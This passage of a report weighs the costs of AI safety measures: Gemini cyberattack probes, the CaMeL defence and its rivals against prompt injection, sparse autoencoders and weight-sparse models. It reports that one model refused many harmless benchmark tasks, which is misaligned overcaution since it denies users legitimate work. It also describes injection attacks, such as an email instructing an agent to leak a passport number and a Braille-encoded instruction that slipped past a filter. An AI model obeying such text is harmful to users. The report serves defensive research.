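Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for its own models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the prompt. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in the public versions of Gemini.

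The reported savings are larger than Anthropic's. Classifying a prompt with a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as with a language model, and a cascade of a probe and Flash costs about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything. Both figures are relative to the cost of another classifier, not the cost of serving Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that monitoring with a model as capable as the guarded one could double the total cost. A fiftieth of that added cost would be an overhead of about 2%, which is close to the estimates for Claude.

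The published figures here are also not quite consistent. The paper reports that 8% of queries go to Flash at the best setting, but an appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. If every query cost the same, the cascade would cost 1/12 or 1/33 as much as Flash alone. A 50-fold reduction is possible if the queries that reach Flash are shorter than average, which is plausible because some of the test prompts run to more than 900,000 tokens.

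The accuracy results favour probes less than Anthropic's do. On a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, Flash scored 2.04% and the probe chosen for further tests scored 2.64%. A cascade of the two did slightly better than Flash, though with wide error bars. The probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, and Flash on 0.3%. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story, and Flash missed 21%.

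Google's false alarm rate of 0.7% is 14 times Anthropic's 0.05%, but the comparison is unfair to Google because coding requests resemble hacking requests much more than everyday chat resembles weapons research, and the 0.7% is for a probe alone. The right figure to compare would be the deployed system's refusal rate, which Kramár and colleagues don't give.

The team reports some information about training cost, which Anthropic doesn't. Probes trained on short prompts often fail on very long ones. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much, mostly because the activations were too large to fit in the chips' memory. The team then designed probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. One had an error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for the version trained on long prompts. A developer can see how much the extra training would reduce the error, but can't tell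 whether 22 times the base cost is large or trivial without knowing the base cost.

### Costs that neither developer reports

Neither company gives the total compute for building its classifiers. Anthropic's total would include writing the synthetic examples with a language model, fine-tuning the classifiers and running the guarded model over the training data to get its activations. Google's would include training each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and an automated search through about 2,500 probe designs. Like the compute for building the data filter described earlier, this compute doesn't grow with the number of requests, so it probably comes to very little per request for a company with Anthropic's traffic. A smaller developer would have fewer requests to spread it over. Developers also have to train a new probe for each model release, because a probe reads the activations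 of one particular model.

The overheads also exclude labour and red-teaming. Sharma and colleagues disclose that Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its 2025 reward programme, but they don't count it as a cost of the method.

None of the papers reports throughput, or latency in seconds. Sharma and colleagues list time to first token among their requirements for a practical defence but don't report it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a cascade delays the few requests that reach its second stage. An average would understate the delay for those requests. If the second check took one second and the system held the answer until the check finished, the mean wait would rise by only 0.055 seconds, but about one request in 18 would take a second longer.

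Some of these gaps are deliberate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write that they can't report the true costs of their methods "for commercial reasons", because the figures depend on confidential details of the model's architecture. They use illustrative values instead, such as 0.1% for a probe. This report guessed earlier that companies leave out cost figures to protect commercial secrets, and here a company's own researchers confirm it. Secrecy doesn't explain the missing latencies, because any customer can time Claude's answers, and Anthropic could publish the added delay without revealing the size of any model.

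## CaMeL and other agent defences: more tokens and fewer finished tasks

A probe that monitors a chat model can add as little as 1% to the compute needed for an answer. The strictest defences for agents add far more, because they change how the agent does its work. Most of them target prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads, such as an email or a web page, as an instruction. For example, an email could contain an instruction to forward the user's passport number to a stranger, and the assistant might follow it.

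CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), blocks nearly all prompt injection attacks in tests. But it uses several times as many tokens as an undefended agent and finishes fewer tasks.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison described in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). One model controls the tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a later extension, describes how CaMeL puts this into practice. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague:

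1. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. To get the summary, the interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
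4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy (a small Python function) examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or blocks it.

A malicious instruction in the notes may cause the quarantined model to write a bad summary, but the model can't add a step to the program. The policies guard against a subtler attack, in which text in the notes changes a value the program uses, such as the recipient's address.

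This design makes CaMeL slower and less able to finish tasks. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, attributes the slowness to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) found that most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one, but CaMeL can only follow paths already in its program.

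Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to process that output without ever receiving it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this a modest, one-time job, and it would count as a development tax in Leike's scheme.

### Tasks finished on AgentDojo

Most of these measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workspace, Slack, banking and travel settings. Researchers run the tasks without attacks to measure utility, then plant malicious instructions in the tool results to measure security. The table shows the share of tasks finished when there was no attack.

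| Study | Model | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 38.0% |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.0% |

The GPT-4o row comes from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), and the other two come from *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Both papers propose rival defences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they compared its published score with their own undefended run. Some of the 29-point gap may therefore come from differences in set-up.

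Other figures vary even more. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, quote a completion rate of 67%, while *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL finished only 29 of the 97 tasks, or 30%. No attack succeeded in that test or in He and colleagues' tests. Completion rates vary much more than the security results, so a developer should treat any single figure for lost tasks as specific to the model and set-up tested.

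The loss also depends on how often the agent is under attack, because attacks distract an undefended agent from the user's task. Under attack, GPT-4o finished 50.0% of tasks without a defence and 54.5% with CaMeL. If these rates held in use, CaMeL would finish more tasks overall than an undefended agent only when attacks affected more than about 87% of tasks, so the case for using it has to rest on the harm it prevents.

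### What one task costs

Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted tokens per task with GPT-4o. The illustrative prices below use the rates given earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, median | 2,004 | 271 | 1.0 cents |
| CaMeL, median | 3,643 | 585 | 2.0 cents |
| No defence, mean | 3,764 | 303 | 1.6 cents |
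| CaMeL, mean | 13,463 | 1,843 | 6.8 cents |

The paper's text says that CaMeL needs 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens "for the median task". The medians in its table give ratios of 1.8 and 2.2. The stated figures may be medians of the ratios for individual tasks, which can differ from the ratio of two medians, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

A developer's bill is the mean cost per task multiplied by the number of tasks, so a budget should use the multiples for mean token use, which are 3.6 for input and 6.1 for output, rather than either of the earlier sets. CaMeL's mean is much higher than its median because a few tasks use a great many tokens. At these prices, a million tasks would cost about $68,000 with CaMeL and $16,000 without it, a multiple of 4.3. Applying the multiples of 2.82 and 2.73 to the undefended bill would give an estimate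 of about $44,000.

These prices cover attempts, including failed ones. If failed attempts are worth nothing, the developer has to recover their cost from the tasks that succeed:

cost per completed task = price of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

no defence: 1.58 cents ÷ 0.830 = 1.9 cents

CaMeL: 6.80 cents ÷ 0.536 = 12.7 cents

The multiple rises from 4.3 to 6.7 because CaMeL costs more per attempt and fails more often. If the plan needs information that CaMeL hides from the planning model, the task may fail however many times the agent tries it, so a customer who pays 12.7 cents can't be sure of getting a given task done.

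When an agent fails to finish a task, someone may have to do it by hand, which can cost more than the tokens. Suppose each failure takes $1 of an employee's time. The average task then costs 19 cents without a defence (1.6 cents for tokens and 17.0 for labour) and 53 cents with CaMeL (6.8 and 46.4). About 85% of the added cost comes from unfinished tasks. For work like this, a developer would gain more from raising CaMeL's completion rate than from halving its token use.

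### IPIGuard, GuardAgent and the problem of ranking

*IPIGuard* (2025) also has the agent plan before it reads outside data, by drawing up a graph of the tool calls it expects to make and the results each call depends on. The defence then restricts new calls prompted by that data. It's less strict than CaMeL because the agent can still use tools that only read information.

He and colleagues ran both defences and their own, AttriGuard, on AgentDojo. AttriGuard reruns the agent with the instructions in outside text weakened, and blocks any tool call the agent no longer makes. All the figures below are from the same attack, so they meet Shahriar and colleagues' recommendation to measure utility and cost under attack.

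| Model and defence | Seconds per task | Tokens per task | Tasks finished | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, none | 11.5 | 12,735 | 33.2% | 32.9% |
| Gemini, CaMeL | 165.5 | 149,299 | 42.2% | 0% |
| Gemini, IPIGuard | 102.9 | 56,000 | 59.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemini, AttriGuard | 32.4 | 13,575 | 52.8% | 0% |
| Llama, none | 14.2 | 23,237 | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| Llama, CaMeL | 105.4 | 92,962 | 39.7% | 0% |
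| Llama, IPIGuard | 51.5 | 75,509 | 50.7% | 1.8% |
| Llama, AttriGuard | 41.2 | 46,384 | 45.8% | 0% |

He et al. write that CaMeL and IPIGuard raise latency by one to two orders of magnitude, but their table shows increases of 3.6 to 14.4 times. They also put CaMeL's token use at about five times the baseline, while the table gives about 12 times on Gemini and 4 times on Llama. The token counts cover only the main agent, not any helper models, which makes AttriGuard look more efficient than it is. On Gemini, its reported token use is only 7% higher than the undefended agent's, but it takes almost three times as long.

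On Gemini, IPIGuard raised the completion rate from 57.6% to 73.9% even without an attack. According to He and colleagues, the undefended agent often stopped to ask the user for the current time, and IPIGuard's fixed order of calls reduced this. A better prompt might have done the same, so the gain may be due as much to a weak baseline as to the defence.

On Gemini, IPIGuard used nearly four times as many tokens as the survey reported (56,000 against 14,605), and its delay was more than seven times as long (102.9 seconds against 13.88). A table that put the survey's delay for IPIGuard beside He and colleagues' delay for CaMeL would make IPIGuard look about twelve times as fast. In the shared test, it was only 1.6 times as fast on Gemini and twice as fast on Llama.

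IPIGuard took half as long on Llama as on Gemini but used 35% more tokens, so which set-up ranks as more efficient depends on whether time or tokens are measured. The difference in time may partly reflect hardware and traffic.

In *GuardAgent* (2024), a second agent turns safety rules into code and checks what the first agent does. The tests cover who may see which records in a healthcare system and what a web agent may do. GuardAgent's token count covers checking an agent's actions against rules, whereas CaMeL's covers planning and completing an office task. Cost-controlled agent leaderboards help compare such systems only when the agents do the same tasks.

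### Does a stronger model lose less?

CaMeL's losses might shrink as models improve, because a better planning model should foresee more of what could happen. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with five models on two benchmarks in which a lead agent delegates work to specialised agents. MultiAgentDojo is their adaptation of AgentDojo, and AssetOpsBench covers industrial maintenance. "Kept" is the share of the undefended score that remains when each agent runs CaMeL.

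| Model | MultiAgentDojo, none → CaMeL | Kept | AssetOpsBench, none → CaMeL | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% → 84.4% | 93% | 88.4% → 67.0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% | 85% | 87.5% → 82.1% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% | 49% | 81.2% → 64.3% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% | 55% | 75.9% → 55.4% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% → 13.4% | 48% | 64.3% → 20.5% | 32% |

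On MultiAgentDojo, the two strongest models keep 85% or more of their score and the others keep about half. The trend is weaker on AssetOpsBench, where Fable 5 loses 21 points, more than GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models probably do lose less, but a developer can't assume that the next model will lose less than the last.

Fable 5's 93% is also less reliable than it looks. The model refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it identified the benchmark as a security test, and the table excludes those tasks, leaving only 45 of the 97. The drop from 91.1% to 84.4% is therefore a difference of three tasks. With refused tasks included, the drop is from 69.1% to 53.6%.

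Better planning can't remove the loss entirely. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the agent has to take its steps from the email, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

CaMeL may also benefit stronger models less. Without it, attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 36.1% of MultiAgentDojo tests, against Fable 5 in 1.5% and against GPT-5.5 in none. On this benchmark, CaMeL lowers GPT-5.5's utility by 13 points and adds no measurable protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is safe, since attackers who adapt to their target have broken every frontier model in a large public competition. But a developer can't tell from a test with no successful attacks whether CaMeL's protection is worth the 13-point loss.

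The results of these experiments don't include token counts or latency, so it's unclear whether stronger models also reduce CaMeL's token multiple, for example by writing programs that need fewer corrections. CaMeL also ran without any policies. Real policies would block some tool calls, which would probably stop some legitimate tasks.

Securing delegation between agents reduces utility further. When a lead agent copies text from a web page into its request to another agent, the second agent treats that text as a trusted instruction. A few attacks succeeded this way even though every agent ran CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues blocked them with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data between agents separately. They call the additional loss of utility modest, which is true for Fable 5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's task completion on MultiAgentDojo fell from 42.3% to 26.8%. It lost more than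 a third of the tasks it could still do, to prevent attacks that had succeeded 0.4% of the time.

### Attempts to lower the cost

The planning burden can grow quickly when agents use computers. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write instructions for every window or pop-up that might appear. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. Developers still pay for the unused half as output tokens, which are more expensive than input tokens.

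The adapted system kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. Smaller open models improved by up to 19%, the opposite of the pattern on MultiAgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds. A user would have to pay for all the attempts and find out which one worked.

Tallam and Miller suggest ways to reduce CaMeL's overhead. A developer could reuse plans for common requests, extract data from structured files with ordinary code, and have the quarantined model read many documents in one call. They say that the first two can cut tokens and latency by up to 50%. That figure comes from internal tests at their security company, and they give no details, so it's best read as a guess about what is possible. The ideas are sensible, especially for a business whose staff often repeat the same few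 requests.

Other researchers avoid this drawback by using a different design. *SecureClaw* keeps the usual loop, in which the agent looks at each result before choosing its next step. It finished 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL, though a few attacks succeeded. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) isolates planning to protect agents from malicious tool descriptions, a narrower threat, and uses about 1.45 times as many tokens as an agent with no defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues have a model remove suspicious instructions from each tool result. With GPT-4o, their filter stopped every standard attack and the agent finished 74.1% of tasks, 20 percentage points more than with CaMeL.

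The filter seems to offer a much better trade-off than CaMeL until attackers adapt to it. Bhagwatkar et al. found that an instruction written in Braille got past the filter, which translated it into English and passed it to the agent. He et al. report that adaptive attacks succeeded between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time against defences that had done well against standard ones. CaMeL uses more tokens and finishes fewer tasks in exchange for a main protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. A benchmark with only standard attacks will therefore make CaMeL's trade-off look worse than it is.

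The design has attracted some commercial interest. Shumailov, who helped to create CaMeL, co-authored both the multi-agent and the computer-use studies, and both list him as affiliated with a start-up, AI Sequrity Company. This does not show that customers run CaMeL and accept its extra tokens and lower completion rate. A company that runs it could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing its token bill and completion rate for the same month.

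## Interpretability methods: restating lost capability as lost training compute

Agents that run CaMeL finish fewer tasks, which is an easy measure to understand. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model reaches its answers, usually report damage as a rise in the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Loss is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14% (e⁻²). Few readers could tell whether a rise of 0.02 nats is trivial or serious, so researchers at OpenAI restated the damage as lost training compute.

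### What a sparse autoencoder loses

The activations that a probe reads are hard for a person to interpret, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites one layer's activations in a more readable form:

1. An encoder computes a score for each of a very large number of candidate features.
2. The autoencoder keeps the few highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
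3. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by a list of numbers that it has learned for that feature, and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations as closely as it can.

A good feature responds to something a person can name. For example, OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4 that responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. But activations rebuilt from features never quite match the originals, because they lose whatever the features miss.

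In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. To measure what the autoencoder lost, they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), describes this as roughly ten times less compute and suggests that a full map of a frontier model's concepts may need billions or trillions of features.

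The older way of scoring an autoencoder compares it with setting the activations to zero, and reports what share of the resulting damage the autoencoder avoids. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on that measure. Gao and colleagues give this figure only in a footnote, because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor autoencoder scores well.

The 10% figure is for replacing the activations at a single layer, and a developer who replaced them at every layer would probably lose more. The team also used 64-token passages, which are much shorter than most prompts, so the figure may not hold for long documents.

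### Deriving the conversion

A compute-equivalent loss is the amount of training compute that would have to be removed to reduce capability as much as the method does, or added to restore the lost capability. It is the reverse of the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which is the extra training compute needed to match an improvement. Leike's conversion, described earlier, uses inference compute instead.

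The calculation needs a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts loss from compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that, when developers choose the model size well, loss L falls as a small power of compute C:

L = a × C^(−0.05)

Here a is a constant. If a method raises the loss from L to L′, the equivalent compute C′ is the amount that would have produced L′ without the method. Dividing one loss by the other removes the constant:

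L′ ÷ L = (C′ ÷ C)^(−0.05)

C′ ÷ C = (L′ ÷ L)^(−1 ÷ 0.05) = (L′ ÷ L)^(−20)

For a 1% rise in loss, C′ ÷ C = 1.01^(−20) = 0.82, so the rise is equivalent to training with 18% less compute. Reversing it would take 22% more compute, since 1.01^20 = 1.22. A tenfold cut in compute multiplies the loss by 10^0.05 = 1.122, a rise of about 12%.

Because of the power of 20, a seemingly negligible change in loss can correspond to a large amount of compute. For GPT-3, 18% of pretraining compute is eleven times what OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning in InstructGPT. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) reports that a hundredfold increase in a language model's compute lowered its loss by only about 0.5 nats.

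The conversion also shows how an autoencoder can avoid 98.2% of the loss increase caused by zeroing the activations, yet leave the model equivalent to one trained with 10% of the compute. Suppose that zeroing the activations raised the loss from 2 nats to 15. An autoencoder that avoided 98.2% of that increase would still raise the loss by 0.23 nats, or 12%, which is equivalent to training with about 11% of the compute.

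### How much the answer depends on the law

The derivation assumes that the exponent is known and that loss would fall to zero with enough compute. The second assumption can't be strictly true, because nobody can predict every next word. Many researchers therefore add a term for the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this term but warns that the law is still a local empirical model whose slope varies between settings. The simpler form without the term is still in use, for example in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

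For a law with a floor, the numbers below come from the training runs behind Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted the runs that used less than 10²¹ FLOPs and got a floor of 1.905 nats, an exponent of 0.351 for model size and one of 0.459 for the amount of text. If a developer increases both in the best proportion, the exponent for compute is:

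(0.351 × 0.459) ÷ (0.351 + 0.459) = 0.199

With 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, the law becomes:

L = 1.905 + 0.407 × (C ÷ 10²¹)^(−0.199)

| Assumed law | A 1% rise in loss equals | A tenfold cut in compute raises loss by |
|---|---|---|
| No floor, exponent 0.025 | 33% less compute | 5.9% |
| No floor, exponent 0.05 | 18% less | 12.2% |
| No floor, exponent 0.10 | 9% less | 25.9% |
| With floor, at 10²¹ FLOPs | 24% less | 10.2% |
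| With floor, at 10²³ FLOPs | 45% less | 4.6% |
| With floor, at 10²⁵ FLOPs | 74% less | 1.9% |

Without a floor, halving the exponent nearly doubles the fraction of training compute that a 1% rise in loss undoes. With a floor, that fraction also depends on the size of the training run. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the floor makes up all but 0.065 nats of the loss. A 1% rise is 0.02 nats, almost a third of what more compute could still remove, so it undoes a great deal of training. The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the runs used for the fit, and the 74% could easily be wrong. But if there is a floor, leaving it out clearly understates how much training compute a frontier developer loses when loss rises slightly.

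OpenAI's 10% compute figure could therefore correspond to a 12% or a 2% rise in loss, depending on the scaling law. The compute figure alone doesn't show which, so papers should also report the raw loss and the scaling law. Similarly, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats compute-equivalent gains as a function of scale because a multiplier measured at one scale may not hold at another.

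A loss floor can also make the two halves of the definition give different results. Suppose a method adds 0.1 nats to the loss at every scale. Under the fitted law, at 10²⁵ FLOPs, this is equivalent to training with about 1% of the compute. But extra compute can lower the loss by at most 0.065 nats, so no amount of it would offset the increase.

Fitting a scaling law correctly is difficult even for specialists. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that one of the laws published with Chinchilla didn't fit the data they reconstructed from the original plots, and that rounding the printed parameters had substantially biased its predictions. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual fitting procedure, which starts an optimiser from every point on a grid (4,500 points in the original version) and keeps the best result. Another fit that was nearly as good could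 give a different estimate of the compute needed to reach the same loss. Outsiders have a more basic problem, because developers rarely publish the scaling laws of their frontier models.

### Equal loss and equal skill

Even with the right scaling law, a model with damaged activations isn't equivalent to a model trained with a tenth of the compute just because they have the same average loss. The average includes many easy tokens, such as commas and predictable word endings. A method could preserve the model's predictions of those tokens and damage its predictions of the few on which a proof or a program depends.

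For example, suppose that one token in a thousand is a hard reasoning step, and that a method raises the loss on those tokens by 1 nat and changes nothing else. If the average loss was 2 nats, it rises by 0.001 nats, or 0.05%. With the exponent of 0.05, that is equivalent to training with 1% less compute. But an extra nat of loss makes the model 2.7 times less likely to write the right token. If a proof needs ten such steps, the chance of getting all ten right falls by a factor of about 22,000. A developer who saw only the compute figure would think the method had almost no effect.

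InstructGPT's scores fell on DROP but rose on HellaSwag. A developer considering an interpretability method should therefore look for reasoning and coding scores alongside the compute-equivalent loss, and give the scores more weight than the loss when the two disagree.

There is also some evidence that loss is a fair summary, at least for one kind of interpretable model. In OpenAI's later work on weight-sparse transformers, whose weights are mostly zero, the tokens that were hard for sparse models were largely the ones that were hard for ordinary models. The correlation was about as strong as between two ordinary models trained from different random starting points. These were small models that wrote Python, though, so we can't tell from them what happens to long chains of reasoning.

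### Watching without interfering

The 10% figure would be an alignment tax on GPT-4 only if OpenAI served answers from the rebuilt activations. When a developer uses an autoencoder only to observe the model, the original activations pass through unchanged, so the outputs are the same and the capability delta is zero. In that case, the 10% reflects how much of the model's work the features fail to explain, which limits the safety benefit.

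Observing activations still takes compute, and with a large autoencoder it can take a lot. If the activations at one layer contain 10,000 numbers, scoring 16 million features takes 2 × 10,000 × 16 million = 320 billion FLOPs per token, as much as running a model with 160 billion parameters. A linear probe on the same layer, like those Anthropic and Google use, takes about 20,000 FLOPs per token.

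The compute needed to run an autoencoder depends heavily on its design. The one OpenAI trained keeps the k highest feature scores, so it has to compute every score to find them. A JumpReLU autoencoder, which Google DeepMind prefers, gives each feature its own threshold, so a developer who cares about 50 features can compute only those, for about a million FLOPs per token. Most of the compute then goes to training the autoencoder and finding the 50 features.

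### Gemma Scope and its successor

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders and released them for free. They cover every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The team released them partly because the high cost of training a full set limits research outside industry.

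In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) said the project had used about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. The 15% figure is useful, but its baseline is odd. The project trained autoencoders for three models, while the baseline counts the training of only one of them and excludes the compute used to generate that model's distillation labels (the outputs of a larger model, from which it learned). The share would be smaller if the baseline included all the compute used to produce the three models.

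The technical paper for the second version, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), reports less about compute than the first, giving neither total FLOPs nor a share of pretraining compute. The team trained autoencoders and related networks on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) says this involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The first version stored about a fifth as much data.

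A reader can't work out the missing compute figure without knowing how many tokens each network was trained on. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, training a trillion parameters would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs for every billion tokens, or about 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. Training on ten billion tokens would take about 19%. These estimates exclude the compute for running Gemma to produce the activations, and any savings from skipping multiplications by zero.

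McDougall and colleagues do explain how compute grows with the number of layers. Some of their networks follow features across several layers, and a straightforward implementation needs FLOPs proportional to the square of the number of layers. Software that skips inactive features makes the growth roughly linear, so going from 4 layers to 40 multiplies the compute by about 10 instead of 100. They also initialized the multi-layer networks from trained single-layer ones, which shortened training. Even so, they trained networks spanning all the layers only for the two smallest models.

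Their main quality measure is the increase in the model's loss when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace its original activations. The conversion above uses this increase, so Google could publish the equivalent loss in training compute for each autoencoder if it also published a scaling law for Gemma 3.

All of this will probably take more compute on larger models. The OpenAI team found that, in a series of models built like GPT-4, bigger models needed bigger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy. A poor training method can also waste much of the compute. Without precautions, up to 90% of the features in the team's tests stopped responding to any input, though the team kept this to 7% in its 16-million-feature autoencoder.

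### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers use an autoencoder to try to untangle a model after training. The alternative is to train a less tangled model from the start, which changes the model that users get and so directly reduces its capability.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers by keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can follow.

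The researchers tested the models on 20 small Python tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than the part that remained in a dense (ordinary) model with the same loss. The quotation-mark task needed only 9 connections.

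Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability, for both training and inference. In this report's terms, that is a compute-equivalent loss of 99% to 99.9% and an inference overhead of 9,900% to 99,900%. They hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3. Using GPT-3's own training run as the baseline, training such a model at the present penalty would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

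A sparse model, whose weights are mostly zeros, needs more compute than a dense model that predicts equally well, partly because it has to be much larger. It also uses hardware less efficiently. AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form solid blocks. On an Nvidia H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Training adds to the compute because deciding which weights to keep involves calculations on all of them, including the zeros.

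The researchers list several software improvements that could narrow the gap, but they consider it impossible for sparse models to match the hardware efficiency of dense ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes either developing more efficient training techniques or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. The team began work on the second option by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate between their activations. Changing a feature in the sparse model then changed the dense model's answer in the expected way. Users lose no capability because the dense model stays in service. The researchers also suggest covering only a narrow subject such as deception, which would take less compute than explaining everything.

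### What 2026 has changed

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes weight-sparse models as needing substantially more compute to train, and says that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Experiments have stayed near that size. For example, the models in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) have about 416 million weights, and the sparsest version keeps 42 million of them nonzero.

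The most promising result on lost training compute comes from a different design, a built-in module that represents recognisable concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute, and found that it shifted the scaling exponents by only a small, fixed amount. The paper also trained a version with 8 billion parameters on 1.35 trillion tokens, a far larger scale than weight sparsity has reached. The module needs less extra compute than weight sparsity, but it gives a different kind of understanding because it doesn't expose every calculation the way a sparse circuit does.

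A small drop in the exponent creates a compute penalty that grows with scale. If the module lowered the exponent from 0.050 to 0.049, the penalty would grow by about 15% for every thousandfold increase in scale, which would be easy to accept compared with a factor of 100.

The check on the large model leaves room for a large error in compute. The fits from smaller models predicted its loss to within 0.11 nats. If the loss was about 2.2 nats, the error is up to 5%, which corresponds to a factor of up to 2.7 in compute with an exponent of 0.05. The check could therefore miss a penalty large enough to deter developers from using the design. A direct comparison would need a second 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same text without the module.

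## What efficiency-reporting rules in machine learning achieved

Machine-learning researchers outside safety leave out costs too. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several ways to report compute, and some of the field's largest conferences now require authors to answer questions about it. Authors have become more open about their hardware, but it is still hard to compare costs across papers.

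### Green AI and the cost of a result

In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues started from an estimate that the compute used to train leading models had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They were concerned about carbon emissions and about students and researchers who couldn't afford to take part. They also sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted each paper's claimed main contribution. At each conference, between 75% and 90% of the sampled papers aimed to improve accuracy. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, only 10% claimed a gain in efficiency.

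Their equation for the cost of a research result R has three factors:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the compute needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of training runs used to choose settings such as the learning rate. To keep it simple, the equation leaves out repeated passes over the data and differences in compute between runs.

Authors most often leave out H, the number of hyperparameter experiments. For example, the compute published for InstructGPT's supervised training covered one run, although the team had tried five learning rates.

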